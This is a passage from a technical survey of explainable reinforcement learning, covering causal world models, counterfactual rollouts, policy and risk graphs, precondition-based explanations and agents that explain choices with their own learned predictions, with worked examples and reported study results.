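| Collaboration | 46% | 50% | 81% |

Distal explanations beat no explanation in every scenario, but they significantly beat the original causal explanations only in the collaboration scenario, where naming the action the agent is trying to enable may nearly give away the right answer. The causal explanations were significantly better than no explanation only in the fight scenario, and even that result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056) in a test that compared people's average scores.

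### Learning the arrows from data

The researchers drew all these graphs by hand and acknowledged that this may be infeasible in larger domains. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2023) describes a program that learns the graph. People still choose the variables, but the program determines which current variables and actions influence each variable at the next step.

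The program draws an arrow from x to y if y still depends on x once every other present variable and action is known. In the robot's records, for example, the robot fell on 30% of rainy trips whether umbrellas were up or down. Umbrellas don't help predict falls once the weather is known, so the program draws no arrow from umbrellas to falls. The program has to hold the other variables fixed because two variables can be correlated even when neither influences the other. This can happen because the agent's policy chooses actions based on the state, or because earlier steps affected both variables.

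An appendix to the extended version, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023), proves that this rule finds the right parents under certain assumptions. One is that the next values of different variables are independent given the present state and action. The coffee robot example violates this assumption because its single cup can't be in two places. Another is that no two influences cancel out exactly. The proof also applies to the true probabilities, while tests on limited data can give wrong results.

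For each variable, a neural network then predicts the next value from its parents alone. The network gives each parent a score that depends on the action and turns the scores into weights:

weight of parent i = exp(score of i) / (1 + Σ exp(score of each parent))

The 1 in the denominator is the action's own share. Suppose that when the agent builds marines, the number of marines has two parents, barracks with a score of 2 and game time with a score of −1. The denominator is 1 + 7.39 + 0.37 = 8.76, so barracks get a weight of 0.84, the action 0.11 and time 0.04. With a cut-off of 0.1, an explanation would mention barracks and leave out time. These weights indicate how much the network uses each parent, but they are not measurable effects. The network multiplies each weight by a list of numbers that may be large or small, so a low weight doesn't guarantee a small influence.

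To explain an action, the program simulates the most likely future under the agent's policy, links each variable to the parents that pass the cut-off, and keeps the paths from the present state to a reward. This future would leave out the delivery robot's risk of a fall, as van der Waa's most probable path would.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on a StarCraft II task in which the agent has 15 minutes to train as many marines as it can. They reduced hundreds of variables to six. In one causal chain, the agent raises its supply depots from 7 to 11, then its barracks from 1 to 6, and finally its marines from 0 to 6, which earns a reward of 6. They interpreted this chain as the reason for building depots, which the agent needs for both barracks and marines. But a single depot is enough to permit barracks, and the agent already had seven. The four new ones mattered only if the existing depots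 could not support six marines. The chain does not show whether they could, and finding out would require simulating the game without the new depots.

### Accuracy and the cost of a sparse model

To test whether their method identifies the right causal links, Yu and colleagues built an environment with known causes and misleading correlations. Their method classified 99.3% of the possible dependencies correctly. A method that learned a separate graph for each action reached 97.0%, and one that used only the network's weights, without independence tests, reached 90.0%. In StarCraft II, the weights-only method wrongly inferred, for example, that the number of supply depots increases naturally with time.

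A sparse graph is easier to read, but it can lose accuracy by leaving out useful inputs. Yu and colleagues therefore trained agents on rollouts from their model and compared them with agents trained on two dense models, in which every variable can influence every other. The agents earned very similar rewards in four environments. Compared with agents that learned without a model, all the model-based agents learned faster in two environments, ended with higher rewards in the StarCraft II task, and learned more steadily in the fourth.

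Unlike Madumal's, the explanations in that task therefore come from the model the agent trained on, which makes them more faithful. However, the policy, like Dreamer's, doesn't query the model when it acts.

### Missing causes and missing variables

The learned graph lacked the arrow from workers to money that any StarCraft II player would expect. More workers bring in more money, but the program found no link because the agent had rarely tried building extra workers. The missing arrow could help someone who knows the game see why the agent neglects workers.

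Yu and colleagues interpret another gap in a causal graph less cautiously. They fitted the graph to 150,000 steps by a trained moon lander and found no causes for whether it comes to rest. They conclude that coming to rest is not an important consideration in its policy. But the data may have contained too few informative cases to reveal a cause, so the policy could still depend on coming to rest.

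A hidden common cause has the opposite effect and adds arrows that shouldn't be there. If the robot doesn't record the weather, the program can compare only trips with umbrellas up (30% falls) and trips with umbrellas down (5.6%). It finds a clear difference and draws an arrow from umbrellas to falls, which more data would only appear to confirm.

A hidden cause can also distort the estimated effect of an action. Suppose a human operator drove the robot and used the ramp only in dry weather. The robot would fall on 5% of the recorded ramp trips, but a robot that took the ramp in all weathers would fall on 10%. The proof in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* assumes that actions were chosen using only the recorded state. This assumption holds for an agent that sees nothing else, but it may fail for records of human decisions, or for an agent that acts on camera images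 when the causal model has only six variables.

In his 2021 doctoral thesis, Sergei Volodin tried to avoid having people choose the variables. According to Yu and colleagues, his method extracts hidden variables from raw observations and learns a sparse causal graph over them. They object that it gives no insight into the agent's behaviour. The variables are also unnamed, like OP3's slots.

In 2025, Kekić and colleagues used nonlinear causal reductions to explain what makes a trained policy succeed or fail. They added random disturbances to the policy's actions, observed the effect on its total reward and learned a much smaller causal model that summarised the relationship. Because the disturbances are random, no hidden cause can influence both them and the reward. The method can be used only where random disturbances are safe.

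### Replaying the same luck

The question "would the robot have fallen if it had driven more slowly?" is usually about one particular trip. Suppose the risk of a fall on the ramp is 0.1 at normal speed and 0.04 at half speed, and the robot has fallen at normal speed. A new rollout at half speed gives a 96% chance of a safe crossing. This is the right forecast for the next trip, but it ignores what can be inferred from the fall about conditions on the trip where it happened.

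A counterfactual keeps those conditions fixed. Let u be a number between 0 and 1, drawn evenly at random, that measures how good the grip was. The robot falls at normal speed if u is below 0.1 and at half speed if u is below 0.04. The calculation has three steps:

1. The robot fell at normal speed, so u was below 0.1.
2. Change the speed to half and keep u as it was.
3. The robot now falls only if u was below 0.04, which has a probability of 0.04 / 0.1 = 0.4.

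The probability that driving slowly would have prevented this fall is therefore 60%, not 96%, because the fall is evidence of poor grip, which would have made a slow robot more likely to fall too.

The earlier methods don't make this correction. Van der Waa and colleagues run new simulations of both courses of action. Yu and colleagues can use a recorded future for the action the agent took, but they simulate the most likely future for the alternative. If the recorded future was unlucky, the comparison wrongly attributes the effects of bad luck to the action.

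In 2021, Tsirtsis, De and Gomez-Rodriguez held luck fixed to explain past decisions. Given a sequence of decisions that has already happened, such as a course of therapy, their program looks for an alternative sequence that changes at most a chosen number of actions and would have led to the best outcome under the same luck. A therapist could then see which few decisions mattered most in that patient's case.

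### Learning from what would have happened

Holding luck fixed can also help an agent learn. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) builds on a method that judges each action by comparing the total reward that follows it with the average from other rollouts that start in the same state. If those rollouts are sampled with new luck, the difference reflects both the action and luck. *Look Back* replaces them with counterfactual rollouts that share the luck of the real one.

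In their simplest test, the agent sees a number c and picks a number a, and the reward is σ² − (c − a − u)², where u is random noise with standard deviation σ. The best choice is a = c. If c is 3 and σ is 5, choosing 3 earns 4 more on average than choosing 1. The difference between the two rewards has a standard deviation of about 54 when each choice gets its own noise, and 20 when they share the noise. The number of comparisons needed for a reliable estimate grows with the square of the standard deviation, so sharing the noise reduces that number about sevenfold. In the experiments, the agents that used fresh rollouts did much worse as the noise increased, while those that used counterfactuals learned faster and more steadily.

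A counterfactual model can also be easier to learn than an ordinary one. An ordinary model of a game has to predict which obstacle will appear next, but a counterfactual model can copy the obstacle that did appear and change only what the action affects. Kim and colleagues compare this to the difference between generating a picture and editing one. The advantage depends on the action's effect being simpler than everything else that happens.

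Training such a model directly requires pairs of outcomes with different actions but the same chance events, which a simulator can supply and the real world can't. The researchers instead started with an ordinary diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an image, and applied it to Chrome's dinosaur game, in which a running dinosaur jumps over cacti and ducks under birds. They ran the model in reverse to recover the noise behind a real frame, then ran it forwards from the same noise with another action. The obstacles in the resulting images differed from the real ones about a quarter as much as those in predictions made from fresh noise.

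| Average of 15 training runs | Collisions per obstacle | Survival time |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh rollouts, real game | 7.31% ± 14.21 | 103.6 ± 29.0 |
| Counterfactual rollouts, real game | 3.29% ± 0.36 | 113.9 ± 7.9 |
| Fresh rollouts, learned model | 7.89% ± 14.10 | 97.5 ± 28.2 |
| Counterfactual rollouts, learned model | 3.77% ± 1.15 | 109.0 ± 18.9 |

If the ± figures are standard deviations, one very bad run may be skewing the averages for fresh rollouts. Fourteen runs near 3.6% and one near 60% would give almost the same mean and spread as the top row. The counterfactual method would then be more reliable, but not much better in a typical run.

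The diffusion model's internals are no easier to interpret than those of other neural models. Its pairs of images could still help a person understand an action's effect by showing the same cactus with the dinosaur standing in one image and jumping in the other. Kim and colleagues built the pairs for learning and didn't test them as explanations.

### Three answers about one fall

The 60% figure for the delivery robot rests on the assumption that poor grip causes falls at both speeds. Other assumptions about the noise fit the same transition probabilities, 0.1 and 0.04:

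| What causes the falls | Chance that half speed would have prevented this one |
|---|---|
| Poor grip, which is worse for a fast robot | 60% |
| Unrelated chance events at each speed | 96% |
| A tailwind at normal speed, a headwind at half speed | 100% |

All three models make the same forecasts for any future trip, so even a perfect record of millions of trips could not show which one is right. Telling them apart would require the robot to cross the ramp at both speeds under identical conditions, which it can't do. In general, P(s'|s,a) limits the answer to a range, here from 60% to 100%, and choosing a value within that range requires an assumption about the mechanism.

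The choice of noise model has little effect on learning, because the agent learns from the average effect, and half speed prevents a net 6 falls in every 100 trips under all three models. Kim and colleagues prove that their learning estimates remain correct on average when they use exact counterfactuals from any noise model that fits the transition probabilities. The choice of model affects only how much those estimates vary.

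The choice of noise model determines the explanation of a single event. Tsirtsis and colleagues used a standard one, the Gumbel-Max model, which gives 60% in this two-outcome case. An accident investigator who relied on that figure would need separate evidence that the ramp was slippery, such as a wheel sensor reading.

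## Explaining trained agents with a simulator or a model fitted afterwards, 2019 to 2026

Many trained agents, including model-free networks and MuZero, have no transition model that a person could read. Explaining such an agent by the consequences of its actions therefore requires a separate transition model. Researchers have either fitted models to logs of experience or used the simulator in which the agent trained. A model fitted to explain an agent that doesn't use the model is called a surrogate.

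Saulières lists 34 works that fit a readable surrogate to a policy, and half of them use decision trees. These trees show which action the agent takes in each state, but not what state the action leads to.

### Abstract policy graphs

The abstract policy graph adds this missing part. Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, give a five-step program for building it from logged transitions whose states consist of yes-or-no features:

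1. It discards every logged step on which the finished policy would choose a different action.
2. It sorts the remaining steps into one group for each action.
3. For each feature in each group, it calculates how much the feature matters to the value of the state.
4. It finds the most important feature in any group and splits that group in two by it. It repeats this until no feature's importance exceeds a threshold.
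5. It sets the probability of passing from one group to another to the share of steps in the first group that ended in the second.

The formula for step 3 is

importance = (average value without the feature − average value with it) × √(share of states without it × share with it)

and the program ignores the sign. Suppose a robot drives straight on in 100 states. It has a low battery in half of them, and their average value is 6, compared with 10 for the others. The importance of a low battery is 4 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 2, so with a threshold of 1 the program splits the group. But a feature present in only one of the 100 states would need to change the value by more than 10 to cause a split, because √(0.01 × 0.99) is about 0.1. The graph can therefore hide a rare hazard in a group of ordinary states.

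Topin and Veloso tested the graphs on a simulated production task in which some items are ingredients for others. In one graph, a group consisted of all the states in which the agent had items 2 and 3, and the agent's action in those states was to make item 1. Items 2 and 3 are the ingredients of item 1, so anyone who knows the recipe can check that the agent is acting sensibly.

With 15 items, the task has 32,768 states. When the log covered only a tenth of the non-terminal states, the program correctly classified features as important or unimportant more than 93% of the time, rising to 98.7% when the log covered 80% of them. The graph consistently predicted later actions correctly when production had fixed results, but when production had random results, its predictions became gradually less accurate the further ahead they went. As the task grew from 32 states to more than a billion, the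 number of groups grew more slowly than the number of items.

These policies and values came from an exact planning method, so the graphs may be less accurate for a neural network with approximate values. Topin and Veloso had not yet tested the graphs on people. The graphs also can't show why the agent didn't choose a different action, because step 1 removes the evidence about other actions.

### Finding danger in the training log

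*Feature-Based Interpretable Reinforcement Learning based on State-Transition Models* (Davoodi and Komeili, 2021) uses all the logged transitions to explain risk. The program merges nearby states into nodes and draws an arrow wherever the log contains a step from one node to another. It marks a node as risky if the node contains a fatal state, such as a crash. It then marks any node whose arrows all lead to risky nodes, and repeats this until nothing changes.

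To explain the danger in a state, the program collects the nodes within a few steps of it. It then fits a linear classifier, which separates the risky nodes from the safe ones by giving each feature a weight. A large positive weight means that increasing the feature is associated with more risk. For a simulated two-legged walker, one explanation highlighted the angle and speed of the front hip joint. Increasing them would plausibly make the robot fall forward.

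The arrows have no probabilities. The ramp would not count as risky despite the delivery robot's one-in-ten chance of falling, because another arrow leads safely across.

A small grid world shows why an explanation of risk needs transitions. Davoodi and Komeili compared their program with LIME, a general-purpose method that makes small changes to an input and fits a simple formula to the results. LIME placed the danger to the agent's right, where there was lava behind a wall. Davoodi and Komeili's program correctly treated the agent as safe because the transition graph contained no lava within ten steps.

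The program also separated good agents from bad ones. Davoodi and Komeili trained three walkers for about 130,000, 320,000 and 700,000 epochs and plotted how many steps each was from the nearest risky node. The plots differed noticeably, as did those for three simulated moon landers. But a person still had to decide which features were useful. The walker's distance sensors had some of the largest weights yet didn't help explain its falls.

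A final test used hospital records of intensive-care patients and a graded measure of risk. The estimated risk of a patient who died rose well before death, while a survivor's curve looked different. The graph had about 170,000 nodes for 270,000 recorded states, or 1.6 states per node. Davoodi and Komeili warn that when few states merge, every state looks doomed if its run failed and safe if its run succeeded. If these patients' records helped to build the graph, the curves may partly repeat outcomes it already contained. Davoodi and Komeili decline to claim success on this test because they had no robust way to validate the result.

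### Missing rules in the user's own terms

*Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) lets the user choose the vocabulary. It does not fit a whole transition model, because a person who asks about one alternative plan needs only the fact that rules it out.

In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the agent jumps over a skull to reach a key, and a person might ask why it doesn't just walk left. The system tries this foil in the agent's model or a simulator and finds that the action fails. It then looks for a precondition, a fact that must be true for the action to work:

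1. People name concepts such as "on a ladder" or "skull on the left", and classifiers learn from examples to recognise them.
2. The system lists the concepts missing from the state in which the action failed. The list can include negative ones, such as "no skull on the left".
3. It takes random walks from states in the plan and the foil, and tries the action in the states it reaches.
4. If the action works in a state without a listed concept, the system crosses that concept off, because the action doesn't need it.
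5. It reports a concept that remains on the list. If none remains, it reports that the vocabulary is too small to explain the failure.

Step 5 deals with a weakness of many earlier methods, which gave no sign when people had left out a relevant term.

Classifiers make mistakes, so the full version keeps a probability for each concept instead of crossing it off at once. If the classifiers were perfect, the calculation after each state in which the action works and the concept is present would be

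new P(needed) = P(needed) / (P(needed) + p × P(not needed))

where p is the share of all states that have the concept. Starting from even odds, ten such states raise the probability to 0.999 for a concept present in half of all states, but only to 0.74 for one present in 90%. A very common concept would usually be there whether the action needed it or not. In one Montezuma's Revenge example, the correct precondition was so common that its probability reached only 0.511. It still won because the system had eliminated all the others after about 100 samples.

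If the foil works but costs more than the agent's plan, the system looks for concepts that make the foil's actions costly. In an altered version of the game where the player can attack the skull, the system reports that attacking with the skull on the left costs at least 500, while the agent's whole plan costs 20.

The system identified the correct precondition or cost in every test. The tests covered four foils in Montezuma's Revenge and variants of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The Sokoban concepts came from students who had played the game and didn't know the research. Six supplied 25 concepts for one variant, and seven supplied 38 for another.

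Sreedharan and colleagues then ran two kinds of user study with graduate students. In the first, 19 of 20 responses preferred an explanation that gave the missing precondition to one that only identified the failed action. For costs, 16 of 20 preferred an explanation using concepts to a list of each action's cost. The printed p-values don't match a simple binomial test, which gives about 0.00004 and 0.01, but both preferences are significant either way. Participants rated the completeness of the explanations they chose at 3.47 and 3.21 out of 5.

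The second study tested understanding. Participants played a version of Sokoban without being told that they had to turn on a switch before they could push the box. After an invalid action, they saw an explanation and had to start again.

| | Missing precondition | Highlighted areas of the image |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 23 | 25 |
| Average time to finish | 44 seconds | 134 seconds |
| Average number of steps | 36 | 53 |

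Both differences were significant (p = 0.021 for time and 0.038 for steps). The researchers had discarded 12 of 60 responses because the participants didn't report looking at the explanation. The highlighted areas included the switch, but only the other group saw the rule in words. The study shows that a stated rule helps people learn a game, but it didn't test whether they understood an agent that plays it.

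### Changing the environment until the agent does what people expect

An observer may be surprised by an agent without having a complete alternative plan in mind. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms* (2022), Finkelstein, Liu and colleagues looked for a change to the environment under which the agent would have done what the observer expected.

In their example, a taxi surprises an observer by driving away from its waiting passenger. The program first removes the walls from the environment and retrains the taxi. It still drives away, so the walls don't explain the surprise. The program then removes the need for fuel and retrains the taxi, which now goes straight to the passenger. The likely explanation is that the observer didn't know the taxi needed fuel.

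The program can also ignore part of the state, assume that each action has its most likely result, or remove some of an action's effects. It looks for the smallest set of changes that produces the expected behaviour. With 20 possible changes, there are 1,350 ways to choose up to three, and the basic version retrains the agent for each combination. Finkelstein and colleagues save time by starting from the old policy and updating the affected states first. They also try changes in groups. If removing every wall makes no difference, the program doesn't test the walls one by one.

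They tested the search in 12 environments, including two with several cooperating agents. The observers were simulated planners with an incomplete model, such as one without the fuel rule. The exhaustive search matched the expected behaviour best but took up to nine times as long as the fastest method. In the single-agent environments, the fastest method matched at least 84% of the observer's expected actions. Because the observers were simulated, the tests don't show whether a change such as "no fuel needed" would resolve a person's confusion.

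### Showing the alternatives in a simulator

With a good simulator, an explanation can show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) does this for agents driving on a simulated motorway. At each state, its program, COViz, forces the agent to take its second-best action and then lets it follow its usual policy for seven steps. COViz then resets the simulator and continues with the agent's preferred action. One picture shows both futures, with a red rectangle for the car that took the second-best action.

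Showing every state would take too long, so COViz ranks states by the difference between the agent's values for the last states of the two futures. It chose four states for the user studies. If the agent changes lane a moment late but soon ends up in a similar place, the difference is small and COViz leaves the state out.

Amitai and colleagues trained agents with different preferences for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. In two studies, participants saw the paired futures, reward decomposition or both, and had to rank an agent's preferences. Reward decomposition splits each action value into parts for the different kinds of reward. In both studies, participants who saw both explanations understood the agent's preferences better than those who saw only one. Amitai and colleagues acknowledge that the futures don't directly explain why the agent chose an action.

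Lane changes are separate choices, but an insulin dose can take any value in a range. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, trained a second policy to find sequences of doses that improve the outcome while staying close to the original treatment. It maximises

total reward − λ × Σ |old dose − new dose| / (|old dose| + δ)

where λ sets the penalty for departing from the original doses and δ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Changing a dose from 0.02 to 0.03 units therefore counts as a change of about one half. In one simulated hour, the best alternative raised the reward from 12.8 to 13.7. It also followed a rule that fixed the dose whenever blood glucose fell below a certain level.

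A doctor could use this method to see how treatment might improve, but it doesn't explain why the agent chose the original doses. The method also draws new random events for each alternative. Dong and colleagues count a case as a success if at least one of several alternatives earns more reward than the original, so luck can contribute to a success.

### Letting a language model run the simulation

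Users of these tools have to know which one suits their question. In *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a language model chooses the tool for them. A second instance of the model explains the resulting plots, and three more write, check and repair code when the question requires it. The test agent controls two pumps that keep the water in four tanks at the right levels.

A user can ask about a specific action, such as setting a pump to 2.5 volts. It is also possible to ask for "more conservative" control, which the system turns into

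new voltage = previous new voltage + α × (agent's voltage − previous new voltage)

With α = 0.3, if the agent raises a pump from 2 to 4 volts and keeps it there, the conservative version raises it to 2.6 volts and then 3.02. For a completely different policy, such as a controller that only switches the pumps between two settings, the language model writes a program, and the simulator runs it and compares the result with the agent's.

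Kim and colleagues wrote 90 test questions. GPT-4.1 chose the right tool for 97.5% of them with examples and 96.6% without, while the smallest model tested was right for 88.7% and 85.0%. GPT-4.1 also extracted the details of each request, such as times and voltages, without error. For the ten questions that needed a new policy, code generation failed less often and took fewer attempts when one instance of the model suggested repairs. Without these suggestions, the model often repeated the same error.

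The researchers judged the written explanations themselves, using a few examples, and didn't run a user study. The 97.5% is how often the language model chose the right tool, and a model could choose the right simulation but still describe its result incorrectly.

### Counterfactual states in a bike-sharing system

Another kind of counterfactual keeps the policy fixed and identifies a similar state in which the agent would have acted differently. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) compares four ways to find such states. The agent moves bikes between five simulated stations to prevent shortages, and each state has 38 features.

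| Method | How it finds the other state | Time per explanation | Features changed | Plausible states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | a neural network generates it | under 1 millisecond | 69% | 82% |
| RACCER-HTS | tree search from the present state | 191 seconds | 31% | 100% |
| RACCER-Advance | evolutionary search over future actions | 35 seconds | 57% | 100% |
| RACCER-Rewind | evolutionary search over changed past actions | 71 seconds | 59% | 100% |

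All four found an explanation for 99% of the 100 states tested. GANterfactual-RL first needs about 16 hours of training, about as long as RACCER-Advance would take to produce 1,500 explanations. GANterfactual-RL learns from a set of recorded states and doesn't check whether the environment could produce its results. In 18% of cases, it generated an impossible state, such as a station with more bikes than it can hold. The other methods search by running the simulator, so they find only states that can occur.

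The tree search also changed the fewest features, 31% of 38, but that still leaves a person about 12 differences to compare. Gajcin and colleagues note that they didn't measure whether the explanations were useful to people.

### A correct model can misreport the agent

The main objection to these methods is that a surrogate or simulator can model the environment accurately and still misrepresent why the agent acts as it does. The delivery robot, for example, took the ramp because it had learned an incorrect estimate of the risk.

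A correct choice can have the same problem. Suppose an agent learns the Sokoban game with the switch always in the same place by the left wall. It walks along that wall before pushing the box, so it always turns the switch on. The precondition method's explanation would be that the box won't move unless the switch is on. This is true, but the agent may have learned only to follow the wall. If so, it will still walk along the left wall after a designer moves the switch to the right, and its push will fail.

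Sreedharan and colleagues call fidelity to the decision process a critical challenge for post-hoc explanations, but their confidence score measures how likely an action is to have a given precondition or cost. The score could be close to 1 in the Sokoban example.

The risk graph is even less specific to the agent, because Davoodi and Komeili designed it to work for any agent in the same environment. It would produce the same explanation for a careful agent and a reckless one in the same state.

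One way to check a surrogate is to test it on behaviour that wasn't used to build it. This works for an abstract policy graph because its predictions of the agent's actions can be compared with what the agent does. But the new cases must distinguish between possible reasons for those actions. If a switch is always by the left wall, a graph based on the switch and a graph based on the wall will predict the agent's actions equally well. High average accuracy isn't enough either, because a surrogate that is right in 99% of states could still be wrong in every dangerous one.

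Developers can also check a counterfactual state in the bike-sharing system by running the policy on it. This shows whether the agent would act differently there, but not which of the changed features caused the change in action. Testing on new behaviour doesn't help evaluate the risk graph or the precondition method, because neither predicts what the agent will do.

The model-transform method tests its explanations by retraining the agent in the changed environment. This test supports a claim about why training produced a behavior. If removing the switch rule made a newly trained Sokoban agent go straight to the box, the rule would explain why training had produced the detour, but the original agent might still be taking that detour by following the wall.

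The other reply is to claim only that an explanation describes consequences, not the agent's reasoning. That claim holds for the risk graph, the precondition method and the simulated alternatives if the model or simulator is accurate. A doctor deciding whether to accept an insulin dose mainly needs to know what it will do to the patient, but an engineer predicting how the agent will behave after a change to the environment needs to know more than the consequences of its actions.

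The narrower claim also doesn't cover everything people infer from an explanation. Amitai and colleagues asked participants to work out the agent's preferences, but two simulated futures are only indirect evidence of those preferences. The reward decomposition is more direct evidence because its numbers come from the network that chooses the action. In TalkToAgent, the narrower claim covers the simulated results, but the language model's description of them needs a separate check.

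If the agent plans with its own model and the system samples from that model, a precondition found by the precondition method limits the agent's choices even if it is false in the world. The published tests couldn't show this, because the samples came from the games' simulators. The researchers also produced the Sokoban plans by playing the game themselves, so there was no trained agent whose reasons the explanations could have got wrong.

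## Agents that explain choices with their own predictions, 2020 to 2026

From 2020, several groups explained an agent's choices with predictions the agent itself had learned, rather than with a surrogate or simulator it never used. Model-free agents normally learn only values, so these researchers had to change what the agent learned.

### Learning expected visits alongside values

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, argue that nobody can work out from a trained agent's action values which future states those values depend on. In their counterexample, an agent can go up or down from the start. Each action leads to a junction with two exits, one worth 2 and the other worth 1. The agent takes the better exit at either junction, so both actions are worth 2, and so is the start. Someone who sees only that the start is worth 2 can't tell which junction the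 agent expects to pass through.

The theorem covers only problems with more than one best policy, but a value can be ambiguous even when only one policy is best. For example, the delivery robot's value of 9.4 for the ramp could come from an error in the risk or in the payment.

Yau and colleagues therefore had the agent keep a second table as it learns. For each state and action, this "belief map" H holds the expected discounted number of visits to every combination of state and action from then on. Khan and colleagues had computed similar counts from a transition model, but here the agent learns them from experience. The two tables have matching updates:

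Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [r + γ Q(s',a*) − Q(s,a)]

H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + α [1(s,a) + γ H(s',a*) − H(s,a)]

Here a* is the action with the highest value in the next state, and 1(s,a) is 1 for the pair just visited and 0 for every other pair. If both tables start at zero, multiplying each entry of the map by its reward and adding the results gives exactly the action value at every stage of learning. The proof requires the reward to depend only on the state and action. In blackjack the reward also depends on the dealer's hand, so Yau and colleagues added states for going bust, winning, drawing and losing.

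Suppose the delivery robot uses α = 0.1 and its map for the ramp has one entry for crossing and one for falling. It crosses on the first trip, so the entry for crossing becomes 0.1 and the value becomes 1. It falls on the second trip, so the entry for crossing shrinks to 0.09, the entry for falling becomes 0.1, and the value becomes 0.09 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = −4.1. The entries add up to only 0.19, so they aren't yet probabilities, but they fully account for the value. After many trips they hover near 0.9 and 0.1.

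A belief map can therefore show what an agent has learned wrongly. Yau and colleagues trained one blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of recorded experience. When it held 7 against a dealer's 5, its map gave too much weight to going bust after drawing another card, which explained why it tended to stop early. For the delivery robot with its one recorded fall, the map would show the mistaken risk of about 0.01.

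Subtracting one action's map from another's gives a contrastive explanation. In the Taxi game, this revealed two routes that the agent valued equally, which is a real example of the tie in the counterexample. In another state, the map for the second-best action showed the taxi stuck in place.

Yau and colleagues call these outcomes "intended", which claims too much. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes a stricter test. An agent intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good as the one it chose, had that action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome. A robot that takes the ramp expects to fall now and then, but it doesn't intend to, because guaranteeing a fall on the long route would only make that route worse. The map records both the arrival and the fall but doesn't show which one the robot intended.

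The map can also become very large. Taxi has 500 states and six actions, so a full map for its 3,000 action values has nine million entries. For larger problems, Yau and colleagues trained a second neural network to estimate the map. Because this network is initialized at random, the proof no longer holds, and they warn that the result could misrepresent an agent's intention. With or without a network, the agent chooses its actions from the action values and does not use the map.

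### Values computed from predictions

Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, designed an agent that has to use its predictions. People first choose features of the future that they would understand, such as fuel use or a safe landing. One neural network, G, predicts the discounted total of each feature after an action. A second network, C, turns those totals into the action value:

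Q(s,a) = C(G(s,a))

The program trains G on the observed features and C on the rewards. It holds G fixed while updating C, so training C to predict reward can't turn G's forecast of falls into a forecast of something else. The design is circular because G predicts what will happen under a policy that depends on G. Lin and colleagues prove that a tabular version converges under strict conditions on the features, but they have no such proof for neural networks.

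Suppose the delivery robot predicts its payment and its number of falls, and C is simply payment − 50 × falls:

| | Long route | Ramp | Contribution to preferring the long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted payment | 8 | 9 | −1 |
| Predicted falls | 0 | 0.1 | +5 |
| Action value | 8 | 4 | +4 |

When C is not a simple weighted sum, the program averages C's slope along a straight line between the two sets of predictions and uses the averages as weights. The contributions still add up to the difference in value.

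To shorten the explanation, Lin and colleagues adapted a rule that Juozapaitis and colleagues had used for separate kinds of reward. The rule keeps the smallest set of contributions in favour of an action that together outweigh everything against it. For the robot, the falls are enough, since they contribute 5 in favour and the total against is 1. For the Waterloo student, the rule would include the six-course requirement, which Khan's explanation left out although it made the bigger difference.

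The extra structure did not make the agents worse. Lin and colleagues trained each agent ten times on three games and compared it with versions of DQN, a standard model-free method that uses a neural network. In Lunar Lander and Cart Pole, the final performance of all the agents was statistically similar. The third game, Tug of War, is a two-player strategy game built in StarCraft II with thousands of possible actions. An agent with 17 features eventually won nearly every game against the opponent it had trained with. A DQN with the same layout but no training on the features failed to learn, probably because it had to compress all its information into 17 numbers without guidance. Lin and colleagues also simulated each agent's policy to check its predictions, and the errors were small by the end of training.

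The explanations exposed two flaws. In Cart Pole, the agent balances a pole on a cart that must stay on its track. Near the right end, the agent pushed the cart left, mainly because of the cart's position, which makes sense. In the mirror-image state near the left end, it pushed left again, this time because of the pole's angle, according to the explanation. The agent had not learned how much the left boundary matters.

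In Tug of War, the agent faced a new opponent that was attacking the bottom lane. The agent had enough money to defend, but it bought a single building and lost. It predicted that buying more would protect the lane, but gave more weight to damage it expected to do later in the top lane. It had never lost to such an attack in training, so Lin and colleagues suggested training it against more varied opponents.

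The researchers interpreted these selected examples themselves and left user studies to later work. Predicted totals also leave out how events lead to one another. For example, the robot's explanation includes the predicted 0.1 falls but not the wet patch that causes them.

### A model that runs backwards

When an agent doesn't do what people expected, they may be able to change its surroundings even if they can't retrain it. Singh and colleagues wanted to show them what to change.

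A forward transition model can't answer this by itself. If someone wanted the delivery robot to take the ramp, the model can start from the present state, apply that action and predict the robot at the top of the ramp. The person already had that outcome in mind. What they don't know is how the loading bay would have to look for the robot to choose the ramp, and that is a question about the state before the action:

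forward model: P(next state | state, action)

reverse model: P(state | next state, action)

Singh and colleagues added a reverse model to DreamerV3 and trained it alongside the forward one, in four steps:

1. The program takes a sequence of images and actions from the agent's stored experience, the same data that trains the forward model.
2. It removes the rewards and the signals that mark whether the task goes on.
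3. It reverses the order of the sequence and pairs each image with the action that led to it.
4. The reverse model learns to predict the earlier state from the later one and that action, and a decoder turns its prediction into an image.

To explain a decision, the program gives the reverse model the action the person wanted and the state it should have led to. The person then sees the resulting image beside a snapshot of the real scene. If the image shows a table that the real scene lacks, the missing table may explain the agent's mistake.

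The reverse model finds states that usually came before the action and its result, which may differ from the states in which the policy would choose the action. Suppose the delivery robot carried heavy loads on 950 of 1,000 recorded trips and light ones on 50. It always took the ramp with a light load, and took it on a tenth of the heavy trips to explore. The records would then contain 50 ramp trips with a light load and 95 with a heavy one. If both kinds of trip were equally likely to end in a crossing, the reverse model would give a 66% chance of a heavy load. Its most likely image would show a heavy load, even though the robot normally avoids the ramp when carrying one.

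Running the policy on the generated state would catch this mistake. Singh and colleagues don't report having done so.

### The coffee study

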